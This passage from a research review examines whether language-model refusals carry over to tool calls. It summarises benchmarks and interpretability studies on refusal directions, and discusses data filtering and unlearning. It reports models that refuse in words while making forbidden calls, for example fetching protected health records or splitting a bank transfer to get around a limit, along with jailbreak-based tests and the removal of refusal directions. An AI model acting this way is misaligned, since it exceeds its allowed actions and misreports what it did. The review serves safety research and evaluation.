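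The fetching results are more reliable than the harm results because software can record a tool call directly, while a model has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Native speakers checked a sample of the judge's scores in English, Chinese and Hindi, but not in the other four languages. A second judge model's scores matched the first's on 72.7% of the Lao answers it scored and 86.4% of the Swahili ones, and it rated fewer answers harmful in all four of those languages.

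## Does a refusal in words also stop the tool call?

A model can write a refusal to the user and issue a tool call in the same turn. The software outside the model runs that call even when the message contains a refusal, unless a developer has added a check.

*Behavior Beyond Text* gives an example from Gemma 3 27B. A user asked it to quietly fetch a patient's full medical record without an access request. Gemma refused to skip the procedure, citing privacy rules, and offered to look up the record if the user supplied a patient number. But in the same turn, it called the record tool with a made-up number and turned on the option to include protected health information.

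### Refusing before and after the call

Some refusals come before the model has seen any data, and they don't always last. About a third of the fetches for harmful requests in *Before Retrieval Begins* came with a written refusal, but Nawal and colleagues found that the share ranged from none for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. After fetching, Mistral-Nemo gave a harmful answer 86.8% of the time. Those two groups of fetches must overlap:

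P(refusal and harmful answer) ≥ 0.466 + 0.868 − 1 = 0.334

So in at least a third of its fetches, Mistral-Nemo refused in words, fetched the page anyway and then gave a harmful answer. The same calculation gives at least 21% for both Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B.

In other cases, the model uses its tools first and refuses later. Hadeliya and colleagues saw this in agents doing harmful multi-step tasks. They suggest that many tools and sub-tasks have innocent uses, so a model may run a search and refuse only when it reaches the harmful step. That seems reasonable for a search, but a later refusal can't undo a first call that opens someone's medical record or sends money.

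The request affects whether models call a tool. When Nawal and colleagues asked for a harmless summary of the same pages, the seven models fetched them 95–100% of the time, compared with 8–90% for the harmful requests. Replacing the harmful operation in a request with a neutral one changed the fetching rate by an average of 19 percentage points, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. Refusal policies therefore partly apply to tool calls, but less reliably than to written answers.

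### Contradictions within a single run

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) proposed a way to measure this kind of contradiction. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, as assistants in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. A school assistant, for example, had tools that could open student records. The study produced 17,420 usable runs, including 3,887 controls with legitimate requests.

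The researchers used fixed rules, not a judge model, to decide which calls were forbidden. A run is call-safe if the model attempts no forbidden call. It is text-safe if the model's final message contains a refusal and none of the personal data they planted in the tools' output. A run counts towards the GAP rate if it is text-safe but not call-safe. It counts as a leak if the model makes a forbidden call and its message reveals planted data.

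A GAP rate of zero can be a bad sign, because a model that never refuses can't contradict a refusal. Suppose one model refuses 50 of 100 forbidden requests but still makes the forbidden call in 5 of those 50 cases, while another carries out all 100 without refusing. The first model's GAP rate is 5% and the second's is 0%. DeepSeek V3.2 came fairly close to the second model. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, its GAP rate was 1%, yet it made forbidden calls in half its runs.

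Under the same system prompt, GPT-5.2 had a GAP rate of 28% across all runs. But it gave text-safe answers in only 266 runs, and it also made a forbidden call in 211 of those, or 79%. The 28% measures how often the contradiction occurs, but the 79% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a refusal.

The published rates combine all seven of the study's types of forbidden request, most of which use known jailbreak techniques, so none of these figures is a rate for plain requests alone. The rates are still useful for comparing the measures. The table gives them in per cent for a neutral system prompt.

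| Model | Call-safe | GAP | Leak | Called no tool | Call-safe when it called a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 2 | 11 | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 21 | 46 | 22 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 4 | 48 | 21 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 4 | 42 | 7 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 8 | 46 | 19 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 7 | 57 | 14 | 11 |

After making a forbidden tool call, every model shared the data (a leak) more often than it refused (a contradiction).

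Cartagena and Teixeira point out that the models look much more alike in runs where they use tools, and they attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools rather than to better judgement. This is too harsh on Claude, because making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request, and leaving out those runs removes most of Claude's successes. The last column would also be low for almost any model, since in four of the six fields the rules forbid any call to a tool that reads sensitive data.

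Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 legitimate runs. A model that never called a tool would also make none, so we can't tell whether Claude showed good judgement without considering how readily it used tools for legitimate requests.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models for the same contradiction. It used 108 harmful workplace requests, such as deleting documents before a court can ask for them, in five languages. The 21 tools had ordinary uses and neutral names, so a tool's name didn't indicate that a request was harmful. For instance, one tool for processing job candidates could filter them by qualifications or by sex.

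Of 194,368 completed runs, 16,822 included a tool call that could change something, with meaningful details filled in. A judge model labelled 86.2% of these as harmful without any objection and 8.6% as harmful despite a written refusal or objection. In another 4.1%, the model used the tool defensively, for example to report the request to a compliance officer. The remaining 1.2% were unclear.

The contradictory cases therefore made up only about 0.7% of all runs, and one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, produced roughly 600 of the 1,440 cases. The 8.6% figure is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand, and adjusting for the judge's errors in that sample raises the figure to 12.9%, with an interval from 5% to 24%.

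GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no such calls, harmful or defensive. Gemini completed all 110 legitimate tasks in a separate check, so it wasn't avoiding tools or unable to use them. But the harmful requests were obviously wrong, and half the runs included an instruction to refuse unethical requests. With a neutral system prompt and no added social pressure, 12.3% of runs across all 30 models still led to harmful action.

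### Refusals in chat that do not carry over

*Mind the GAP* shows that a model's message and its tool calls can conflict. The subtitle, "Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents", could also suggest that a model which refuses a request in chat stops refusing when it gets tools. The study can't show this, because the models had tools in every run.

*Behavior Beyond Text*, from October 2026, tests whether a refusal in words also stops the tool call. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request comes in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools and added pressure. Five open models received 384 harmful requests in each version, and 20 fixed rules identified unsafe calls. The results here leave out the version with added pressure, but some prompts in the other two versions also gave a justification or used role-play.

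The main measure is the conditional failure rate, which the paper calls conditioned divergence:

conditional failure rate = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

The rate counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model can't get a high or low score simply by refusing more or fewer requests. It ranged from 10% to 52%. The table's last column is calculated from the other three, and all figures are percentages.

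| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, all requests | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 54 | 52 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 35 | 29 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 17 | 13 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 11 | 10 | 14 |

All five models were less likely to make an unsafe tool call for requests they had refused in chat than for requests they hadn't. Refused requests led to unsafe calls less than half as often for Llama, but only slightly less often for Qwen. A chat refusal is therefore only weak evidence that the model won't make the call. Chat refusals are less useful for comparing models, since Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat but behaved very differently with tools.

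Llama's figures may be too low. It made unsafe calls for 29% of harmful prompts in the main test, but for 45–61% in later experiments in the same paper, which looked at signals inside the models. The higher figures are from before the researchers changed anything. The later experiments used samples of the prompts, but sampling alone probably can't explain the difference. The other models' figures were much more consistent between the main test and the later experiments.

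Depending on the model, 11% to 59% of harmful requests led to a tool call, and 73% to 100% of those calls were unsafe. Command R had the lowest conditional failure rate of the five models, partly because it called tools less often in general. It called one for 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called one for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

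Some chat refusals are ambiguous because the model has no tools in the chat version. When asked to fetch a student's academic history and email it somewhere, Llama replied, "I can't fulfill that request." This could be an objection to the request or a statement that the model had no way to carry it out.

Rodríguez and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting a response as a refusal only if the model declines because the action is harmful or not allowed. A reply that only says the necessary tool is missing doesn't count. *Behavior Beyond Text* labels responses as either refused or complied, with no separate label for inability. If some of its chat refusals only meant that the model had no access, the conditional failure rate overstates how often a real refusal failed to carry over to the tool call, though the unsafe calls would still be unsafe.

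In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (March 2026) tried to change only whether the model had tools. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same prompts and policy, with and without a tool for making bank transfers. The policy limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit.

Reported violations rose from zero without tools to as much as 85% with them. However, the zero was guaranteed, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. It is fairer to compare what the models wrote without tools with what they did with them. On the plainest requests, Llama never broke the policy in its written answers but violated it 63% of the time with tools, while Mistral never violated it in either case.

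On harder requests, Mistral's text broke the policy in 18% of cases involving arithmetic and 18% of those describing an emergency, which contradicts the abstract's claim that both models complied perfectly in text. With tools, its violation rate rose to 57% for the arithmetic requests but stayed at 18% for the emergencies.

In the most informative example, the model declined to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, because that exceeded the $1,000 limit. With tools, it announced two separate transactions and transferred $1,000 twice. The model clearly understood the limit, so ignorance of it can't explain the transfers, though it may have missed the ban on splitting payments. Refusing was also easier without tools, since the model couldn't have made the payment anyway.

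On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. Yu, Carroll and Bentley take this gap as evidence that blocking hides nearly half of a model's unsafe intentions. But they measured completed violations in a version of the test that blocked nothing. The 41% is exactly half of the 82%, as it would be if they had divided by all 100 runs, including the 50 in which the software stopped every violation. If they did, the gap is not evidence of how the model behaves.

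### What a forbidden call shows

All these studies count a forbidden call as a failure, but a model can make one for several reasons, including that the prompt directs it to the tool. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts often name the one to use. Naming a tool draws attention to it and may suggest that using it is acceptable. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of this wording.

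Cartagena and Teixeira tested the effect of wording by writing each task in two ways, one naming the tool and one giving only the goal. Only GPT-5.2 showed a clear overall difference, of about 10 percentage points. Naming a tool therefore probably isn't the main cause of forbidden calls, although this test included jailbreaks and used different models. Nawal and colleagues also found that six of seven models still tried to fetch a page for 16–58% of harmful requests when the prompt supplied no web address.

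A model may also call a tool to find out whether the call is allowed. In *Mind the GAP*, the system prompt told models to use the available tools and, if a call was denied, to read the reason and adjust, which implies that something other than the model checks permissions. An office worker might reasonably submit a request to such a system to see whether it was approved. In one run, Claude explicitly reasoned that the tools had their own access controls and left the decision to them.

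When the researchers weren't blocking forbidden calls, however, the simulated tools returned everything, regardless of who asked. A model that made one call to check its access, received private records and then withheld them would count towards the GAP rate. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but think it less likely when there was only one forbidden call, as in 167 of the 219 contradictions that remained under a safety-focused system prompt. But a model checking its access would also be likely to make a single call and then refuse.

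Their stronger argument is that the call is itself the violation, whatever the model does with the result. This is convincing if the tool returns the data, because the records have then already left the database. If a working permission system rejects the call, the attempt does little harm. The model usually can't distinguish these cases in advance, so relying on access controls is risky even when it is well meant.

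Some calls would also have no effect. *Behavior Beyond Text* recorded the calls but never ran them, and Gemma's made-up patient number might have matched no patient or the wrong one. Bonás and colleagues replayed their models' calls in a simulated company and found that 69% of the harmful calls made despite an objection changed something. This figure may be too high, because the simulation recorded a deletion even when the named file didn't exist.

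More realistic tools would help settle these questions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three unnamed models 12 ordinary office tasks with working email, calendar, database and file tools. The requests were harmless, so the test didn't measure refusal, but its scoring deals with two of the problems above. The judge checked what the model had put in an email command, not just what it told the user. If a model never reached the risky step, the judge marked that item as not applicable instead of safe. In one set of tasks, the judge marked 19% of one model's safety items this way.

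The institutes also built their test systems separately and ran the same tasks on both. On Singapore's six tasks, the model with the best safety scores completed 58% of runs correctly and safely in Singapore's system but 35% in South Korea's. Baek and colleagues also saw models behave as if they knew they were in a simulation. If the test system alone can make this much difference, the rate of forbidden calls measured with simulated tools is a poor predictor of the rate in a deployed product.

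## What changes inside the model when tools are present?

When a model refuses a request in chat but makes the forbidden call with tools, it may have failed to detect the harm when using tools, or detected it and made the call anyway. The output looks the same in both cases. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by taking measurements inside models with downloadable weights, so this evidence doesn't cover the leading commercial systems.

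### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If a probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the activations contain information about harm, although the model may not use it.

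Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each one, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, just before the model began its answer, and subtracted the second average from the first:

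r = μ<sub>harmful</sub> − μ<sub>harmless</sub>

They repeated this at every layer and kept the version that had the most effect on refusal and little effect on anything else.

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 0) for harmless ones. Then r = (4, 3), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit direction (0.8, 0.6). To score a new request with activations (4, 2), we project it onto this direction:

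0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4

The harmful average scores 5.8 and the harmless average scores 0.8, so the new request looks more like the harmful ones. Removing the direction would set every request's score to 0. Adding r to the harmless average would turn it into the harmful average.

Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results are stronger evidence than a probe can give, because changing the direction changed the behaviour. But they computed the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, not refused requests with answered ones, so it may combine recognising harm with deciding to refuse.

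Later work suggests that refusal depends on more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cone-shaped regions with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Every direction inside such a cone affects refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Adding any of the directions had much the same effect, making the models refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were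 incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. A model that declines because its documents lack the answer may therefore rely on partly different signals from one that declines because the request is harmful.

### From chat to tools in stages

Rodríguez and colleagues measured how refusal changes as a model moves from chat to tool use. They gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set written for agents, and kept each task's wording the same in five conditions:

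- In plain chat, the model had no tools and was an ordinary "helpful assistant".
- With agent framing, the system prompt described an autonomous assistant with tools, but the researchers supplied none.
- With visible tools, the model could see the tools for the task and seven general ones, such as email and web search, but the prompt told it to answer in prose.
- In a second version with visible tools, the system prompt also encouraged tool calls, though the final instruction still asked for prose.
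- In the last condition, the final instruction told the model to carry out the task with the tools.

The table gives refusal rates in per cent.

| Model | Plain chat | Agent framing | Tools visible | Tools visible, calls encouraged | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
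| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Telling models that they were agents did not weaken refusal; the average refusal rate was 92% in chat and 94% when they were told this. Making tools visible lowered the average to 77%, and every model's rate fell, even though the models were supposed to answer in prose. Encouraging tool calls lowered the average to 69%, and instructing the models to act lowered it to 53%.

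The scoring method changed at the same point where refusal first fell. A judge model scored the two conditions without tools, while software checked the three with tools for calls to the task's tools. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Once tools are visible, a harmful answer in prose seems to count as a refusal, which would understate the drop. But an innocent-looking first step, such as a hotel search, can count as compliance even if the model would have refused later.

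To check the second problem, the researchers let the models continue over several turns until they finished or refused. The refusal rates differed from the single-turn rates by an average of six percentage points, in no consistent direction. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 7.5% of tasks in one turn and 31.6% over several, so its very low refusal rate in the table probably overstates how often it complies with harmful requests.

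The chat rates also need some caution, because some refusals of harmful tasks may still be due to the missing tools. AgentHarm's tasks ask for actions, and in chat the models also refused 23–61% of the harmless tasks. The two Llama models usually refused without giving a reason, so their chat refusals are especially hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B, the Gemma models and gpt-oss cited the harm in nearly all their refusals of harmful tasks.

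A smaller test on privacy avoids some of these difficulties because it used the same system prompt with and without tools. The prompt instructed the models not to disclose private information about other people to unauthorised recipients. In 250 cases, a user asked the model to send someone such information. Qwen3-8B refused 86.4% of these requests in chat and none with tools, while Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate fell only from 81.6% to 70.8%. The fall for gpt-oss, from 34.0% to 29.6%, could be due to chance.

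### Harm still registers, but refusal takes more of it

Rodríguez and colleagues then tested whether the models still represented the tasks as harmful. For each channel, they computed a harm direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless tasks from the average for harmful ones. They measured how well a direction separated the two groups using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful task scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

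The direction from chat scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on tool prompts, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 on chat prompts. The model therefore still contained information about harm when tools were present, and the chat direction could detect much of it.

Refusal rates for tasks with similar harm scores were very different in chat and with tools. In chat, the models refused almost everything, including tasks with low scores, while with tools they mostly refused only tasks above a fairly sharp threshold. For example, if the threshold were 2 in chat and 5 with tools, a model in chat would refuse a task that scored 4.4, but with tools it would make the call. The threshold was higher with tools in all eight models. Among the third of tasks with the lowest harm scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

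It is unclear how far the threshold rose. In five models, the chat threshold was below the scores of all the harmful tasks, so the researchers could not locate it. The same score may also mean different things in chat and in tool use. The harm directions from the two channels had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71, while two estimates from the same channel were nearly identical.

Tools seem to shift the model's whole internal state rather than weaken its representation of harm in particular. Harm scores usually fell when tools were present, but the activations moved about as far along random directions. Much of the shift from chat to action had already happened once the tools were visible.

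Recognising harm is also hard to separate from refusing. The harm and refusal directions were close to parallel, although Rodríguez and colleagues cite earlier work by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues that found separate representations of the two. The claim that models recognise harm but don't turn that recognition into refusal depends on being able to separate them.

To go beyond correlation, the researchers identified neurons in four late layers that contributed more to the harm score in one channel (chat or tools) than in the other, and replaced their activity with its average on harmless tasks. In all seven models with a conventional design, replacing the neurons selected for a channel affected that channel's harm score more than replacing those selected for the other. This pattern did not hold in gpt-oss, which sends each token through only some of its components. Attention heads, another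 part of these models, showed no consistent pattern. The experiment shows that partly different neurons produce the harm score in chat and with tools. It doesn't show that those neurons cause refusals, because the researchers didn't measure changes in behaviour.

Refusals with tools also tended to fail more easily than chat refusals under deliberate attack. Rodríguez and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so a model that reasons before acting might behave differently. They also could not establish which stage of training produces the gap.

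### Restoring the signal

If tools weaken refusal by weakening an internal signal, restoring the signal should bring refusals back. *Behavior Beyond Text* tests this directly in the five models whose chat refusals often failed to stop unsafe tool calls. The researchers computed a direction from harmful and harmless chat prompts, as Arditi and colleagues had, and used it to score matching prompts with and without tools. They then reset each tool prompt's score to that of the matching chat prompt and counted how many unsafe calls disappeared.

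| Model | Signal clearly weaker with tools? | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring it (%) | Prevented because the model made no call (%) | Chat refusals before and after removing the direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 24 | 15 | 78 → 94 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 20 | 13 | 49 → 33 |
| Command R 7B | Yes | 34 | 29 | 68 → 33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 90 | 87 | 66 → 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 13 | 9 | 71 → 59 |

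In all five models, a low score predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. Llama had the highest AUROC even though its average score hardly changed when tools were present. A signal can therefore predict which requests will lead to unsafe calls without explaining why tools make such calls more common.

Restoring the score prevented only 13–34% of unsafe calls in four of the models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, but that figure is based on about 40 unsafe calls, and nearly all of the prevented ones were cases where the model stopped calling tools. When the models still made a call after the change, it was unsafe 80–96% of the time. Restoring the score therefore mainly affected whether a model acted, not whether it chose a safe action. Raising the score further stopped nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama, but it also stopped 87–90% of harmless ones.

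The refusal direction itself may partly explain why restoring the score didn't prevent more tool calls. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction increased chat refusals, when it should have reduced them. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves ordinary responses mostly unchanged. The researchers also restored the score at just one layer, so restoring it at more layers might have prevented more calls.

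These results fit quite well with a higher threshold. If a model needs a stronger signal to refuse when tools are present, returning the signal to its chat level won't be enough. The two studies also measured nearly the same thing by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, though *Behavior Beyond Text* calls it a refusal signal and Rodríguez and colleagues call it harm. The weakened signal may therefore be part of the general shift that Rodríguez and colleagues saw along random directions.

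Another possible cause is a stronger inclination to call tools. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a separate internal direction for the decision to make a call, which works across different tools and subjects. The instructions and tool descriptions around a request create a tendency to call, and the meaning of the request can suppress it. This finding is about tool use in general, but it suggests how a model could make a harmful call even if its ability to recognise harm is intact, since the tendency to call might be stronger than the signal against it.

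### Search queries

Refusing a request and choosing a safe search query may depend on different signals. Yang and colleagues' search-trained models often refused in words but still wrote harmful queries. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations that affects what a model searches for. They compared activations at the start of harmful queries with those at the start of the safer queries that models sometimes write after declining a request. In Qwen2.5-7B, this direction was nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction.

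They then added each direction to the original Qwen model, before any search training, under conditions that made it search before it could refuse. Without either direction, 78 of its 267 queries were safe. Adding the query direction raised this to 158, often by turning a request for instructions into a search about legal consequences or ethics. Adding the refusal direction raised it to 178, but mostly because the model entered the words of a refusal as its search query. Counting safe queries therefore favors the refusal direction, even though only the query direction led to useful searches.

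This is good evidence that a developer can change what Qwen searches for without simply making it refuse. The near-orthogonality is harder to interpret because the harmful queries came from prompts that pushed the model to search early and the safer ones did not, so part of the direction may reflect that difference. Another direction, based on harmful and harmless requests under the same conditions, had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the refusal direction. Yang and colleagues could not extract the first direction from Llama-3.2-3B because that model usually refused without searching.

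They also report that search training moved the models' activations about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end of the most effective direction. This claim is less secure for Qwen than the steering result. As defined in the paper, Qwen's query direction points from safe queries to harmful ones, so adding it should have made queries more harmful, but it made them safer. A reversed sign in the write-up could explain this, and would not affect the angle between the query direction and the refusal direction.

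### Research roles

Chen and colleagues trained two linear probes on the activations of QwQ-32B, the reasoning model they had used to show that refusal weakens in a deep research agent. One probe predicted whether the model would refuse, and was right on 89% of examples kept out of training. The other predicted whether the text was harmful, and was right on 91%.

Plain harmful questions fell mostly on the refusal side of the first probe's boundary. Adding a role moved them slightly towards the other side, and giving the model a task the agent had derived from the question moved most of them across the boundary. But the new wording may have made some of these tasks harmless, so the shift alone doesn't show that the role suppressed a refusal the model should have made. In the writing role, the second probe consistently classified the accumulated material as harmful while the first indicated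 no refusal.

The harmfulness probe could also have learned to treat the absence of a refusal as a sign of harm, because its harmful examples included dangerous questions with helpful answers and its harmless examples included the same kind of question with a refusal. If so, the probe's training would partly explain a result of "harmful but not refusing" in the writing role.

Chen and colleagues also tested the refusal direction by subtracting it while the agent ran, keeping the prompt, role and web access the same. The share of responses judged not to be refusals rose from 8% to 32%. This shows that the direction affects refusal inside the agent, but it doesn't show that assigning a role weakens refusal through that direction. To test that, they would need to restore the signal in the role tasks and see whether the refusals returned.

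### Can these signals explain the gap?

Models probably don't make harmful tool calls only because they fail to notice the harm. The best evidence is that a direction learned in chat still separates harmful tasks from harmless ones when tools are present. Results from the research agent's writing role also suggest this, but they are weaker evidence because of how Chen and colleagues trained the probe.

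Researchers disagree more about whether tools weaken the usual refusal mechanism or activate a partly different one. *Behavior Beyond Text* reports similar directions for chat and tool prompts in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma 3, with cosines of 0.74 to 0.80, and infers that tools weaken an existing signal in those models. Rodríguez and colleagues found less similar directions and partly different neurons, and emphasise a change in mechanism. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-70B and found nearly the same cosine, at 0.21 and 0.26. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from testing different models. Even within the Gemma family, the cosine was 0.80 for the Gemma 3 model but only 0.22 to 0.25 for the two Gemma 4 models.

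Correlations show what information the activations contain and how it changes with the channel. Most of the interventions go further and show that changing a signal can change a refusal, a query or a harm score. But to show that a change in the signal causes the gap, researchers have to close the gap by undoing that change. Only *Behavior Beyond Text* tried this, with a restoration test, and most of the unsafe calls remained in four of five models.

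These experiments also varied the tools, the role or the training rather than the documents, so they can't explain why some models become more willing to answer when a relevant page is pasted into the prompt. Researchers could take the same measurements with the same page pasted in, fetched in an earlier turn, or fetched in the same turn as the request, keeping the page and the request in the same order each time. If the refusal threshold rose only in the last case, that would support the idea that fetching commits a model to answering.

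## Do limits on memorised material survive when the model can look it up?

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place and changes what the model does with it. Developers also try to keep some material out of the weights, including knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, long passages of copyrighted books, and private information about people. A model can't recite this material from memory if it never stored it, but it may still be able to repeat it from a page it retrieves.

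### Taking knowledge out of the weights

Developers can remove material before training through data filtering, in which software scans the pretraining text and drops documents on the unwanted subject. They can also remove it after training through unlearning, which trains the model further so that it stops producing certain information but keeps its other abilities. Ideally, the unlearned model behaves like one that never saw the material. Retraining from scratch without the material would achieve this exactly but costs too much to repeat for every removal, so most unlearning methods only approximate it. The tests in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered many supposedly unlearned facts without giving the models any new information, so some methods seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

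Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argued that even perfect removal wouldn't be enough. In their example, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer wants a model that can't reason about tigers and removes the concept completely. The model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, so a user can describe a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about tigers again:

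M(x) ≈ M′(context + x)

Here M is the original model, M′ is the model after removal, and x is a question about the removed subject. The argument also applies to a model that never saw the material, which is the best result any unlearning method could achieve. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into a model and what comes out.

The paper makes a conceptual argument, without experiments, and the problem it describes is less worrying when the user has to supply the missing information. Someone who can explain the hardest step of a dangerous process to a model already knows that step, so removing it from the model's memory has still mostly achieved its purpose. Retrieval weakens this reassurance, because the user only needs to know what to ask for and a search engine can find the explanation.

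### Giving a filtered model the missing page

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The researchers wanted the models to be ignorant of biology relevant to biological weapons, and measured this with questions about related but less dangerous knowledge. Their stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless.

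The filtering worked well when the models had to answer from memory. On one version of the test, the models scored no better than chance, and their general knowledge showed no clear loss. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times as many as models with the other safeguards the researchers tested.

The team then created an "open-book" test by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights but hadn't affected the models' ability to use them when the prompt supplied them.

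This test probably understates how much missing knowledge still limits a model that can look things up. Finding a statement in one paragraph is much easier than reconciling several papers or working out why an experiment failed, and a model that lacks knowledge of the field may do badly at both of these harder tasks. The researchers also supplied the right abstract, so we don't know whether such a model could have found it with its own queries.

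*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides some evidence that ignorance can go deeper. The study filtered medicine out of the training data as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When individual tokens were removed, the largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models repeated medical terms from health questions but almost always used them wrongly. However, these models had no more than 1.8 billion parameters and answered without a reference text, so a larger model with a good textbook page might do much better.

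Filtering also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the target material but discarded over 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it discarded was on target.

O'Brien and colleagues found that one safeguard, circuit breaking, did make models worse at using supplied text. It trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activity, which disrupts the processing of that text. Models trained this way did badly on the questions even when the supplied text contained the answer. But the protection soon disappeared when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. Combining the two safeguards protected against more cases, although it failed in every model when the researchers both retrained the model on the subject and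 supplied the passage.

### Ignorance and refusal

Refusal training makes a model more likely to decline harmful requests, while filtering and unlearning mostly reduce its ability to answer them. This difference matters for retrieval, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| | Willing to answer | Able, if willing | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable model, from memory | 10% | 100% | 10% |
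| Knowledgeable model, with a page | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Ignorant model, from memory | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Ignorant model, with a page | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The model that lacks the material can get it from a retrieved page, and it rarely refuses requests. A tester who used only plain chat would miss this and choose that model.

Keeping material out of a model's memory is most useful when people can download the model and train its refusals away, which usually takes no more than a few hundred training steps. It also helps when a user persuades a model to answer, because the model can't answer accurately. Both benefits disappear if the prompt contains the missing facts. The model can still refuse to pass on what it has just read, even if retrieval makes refusal less likely.

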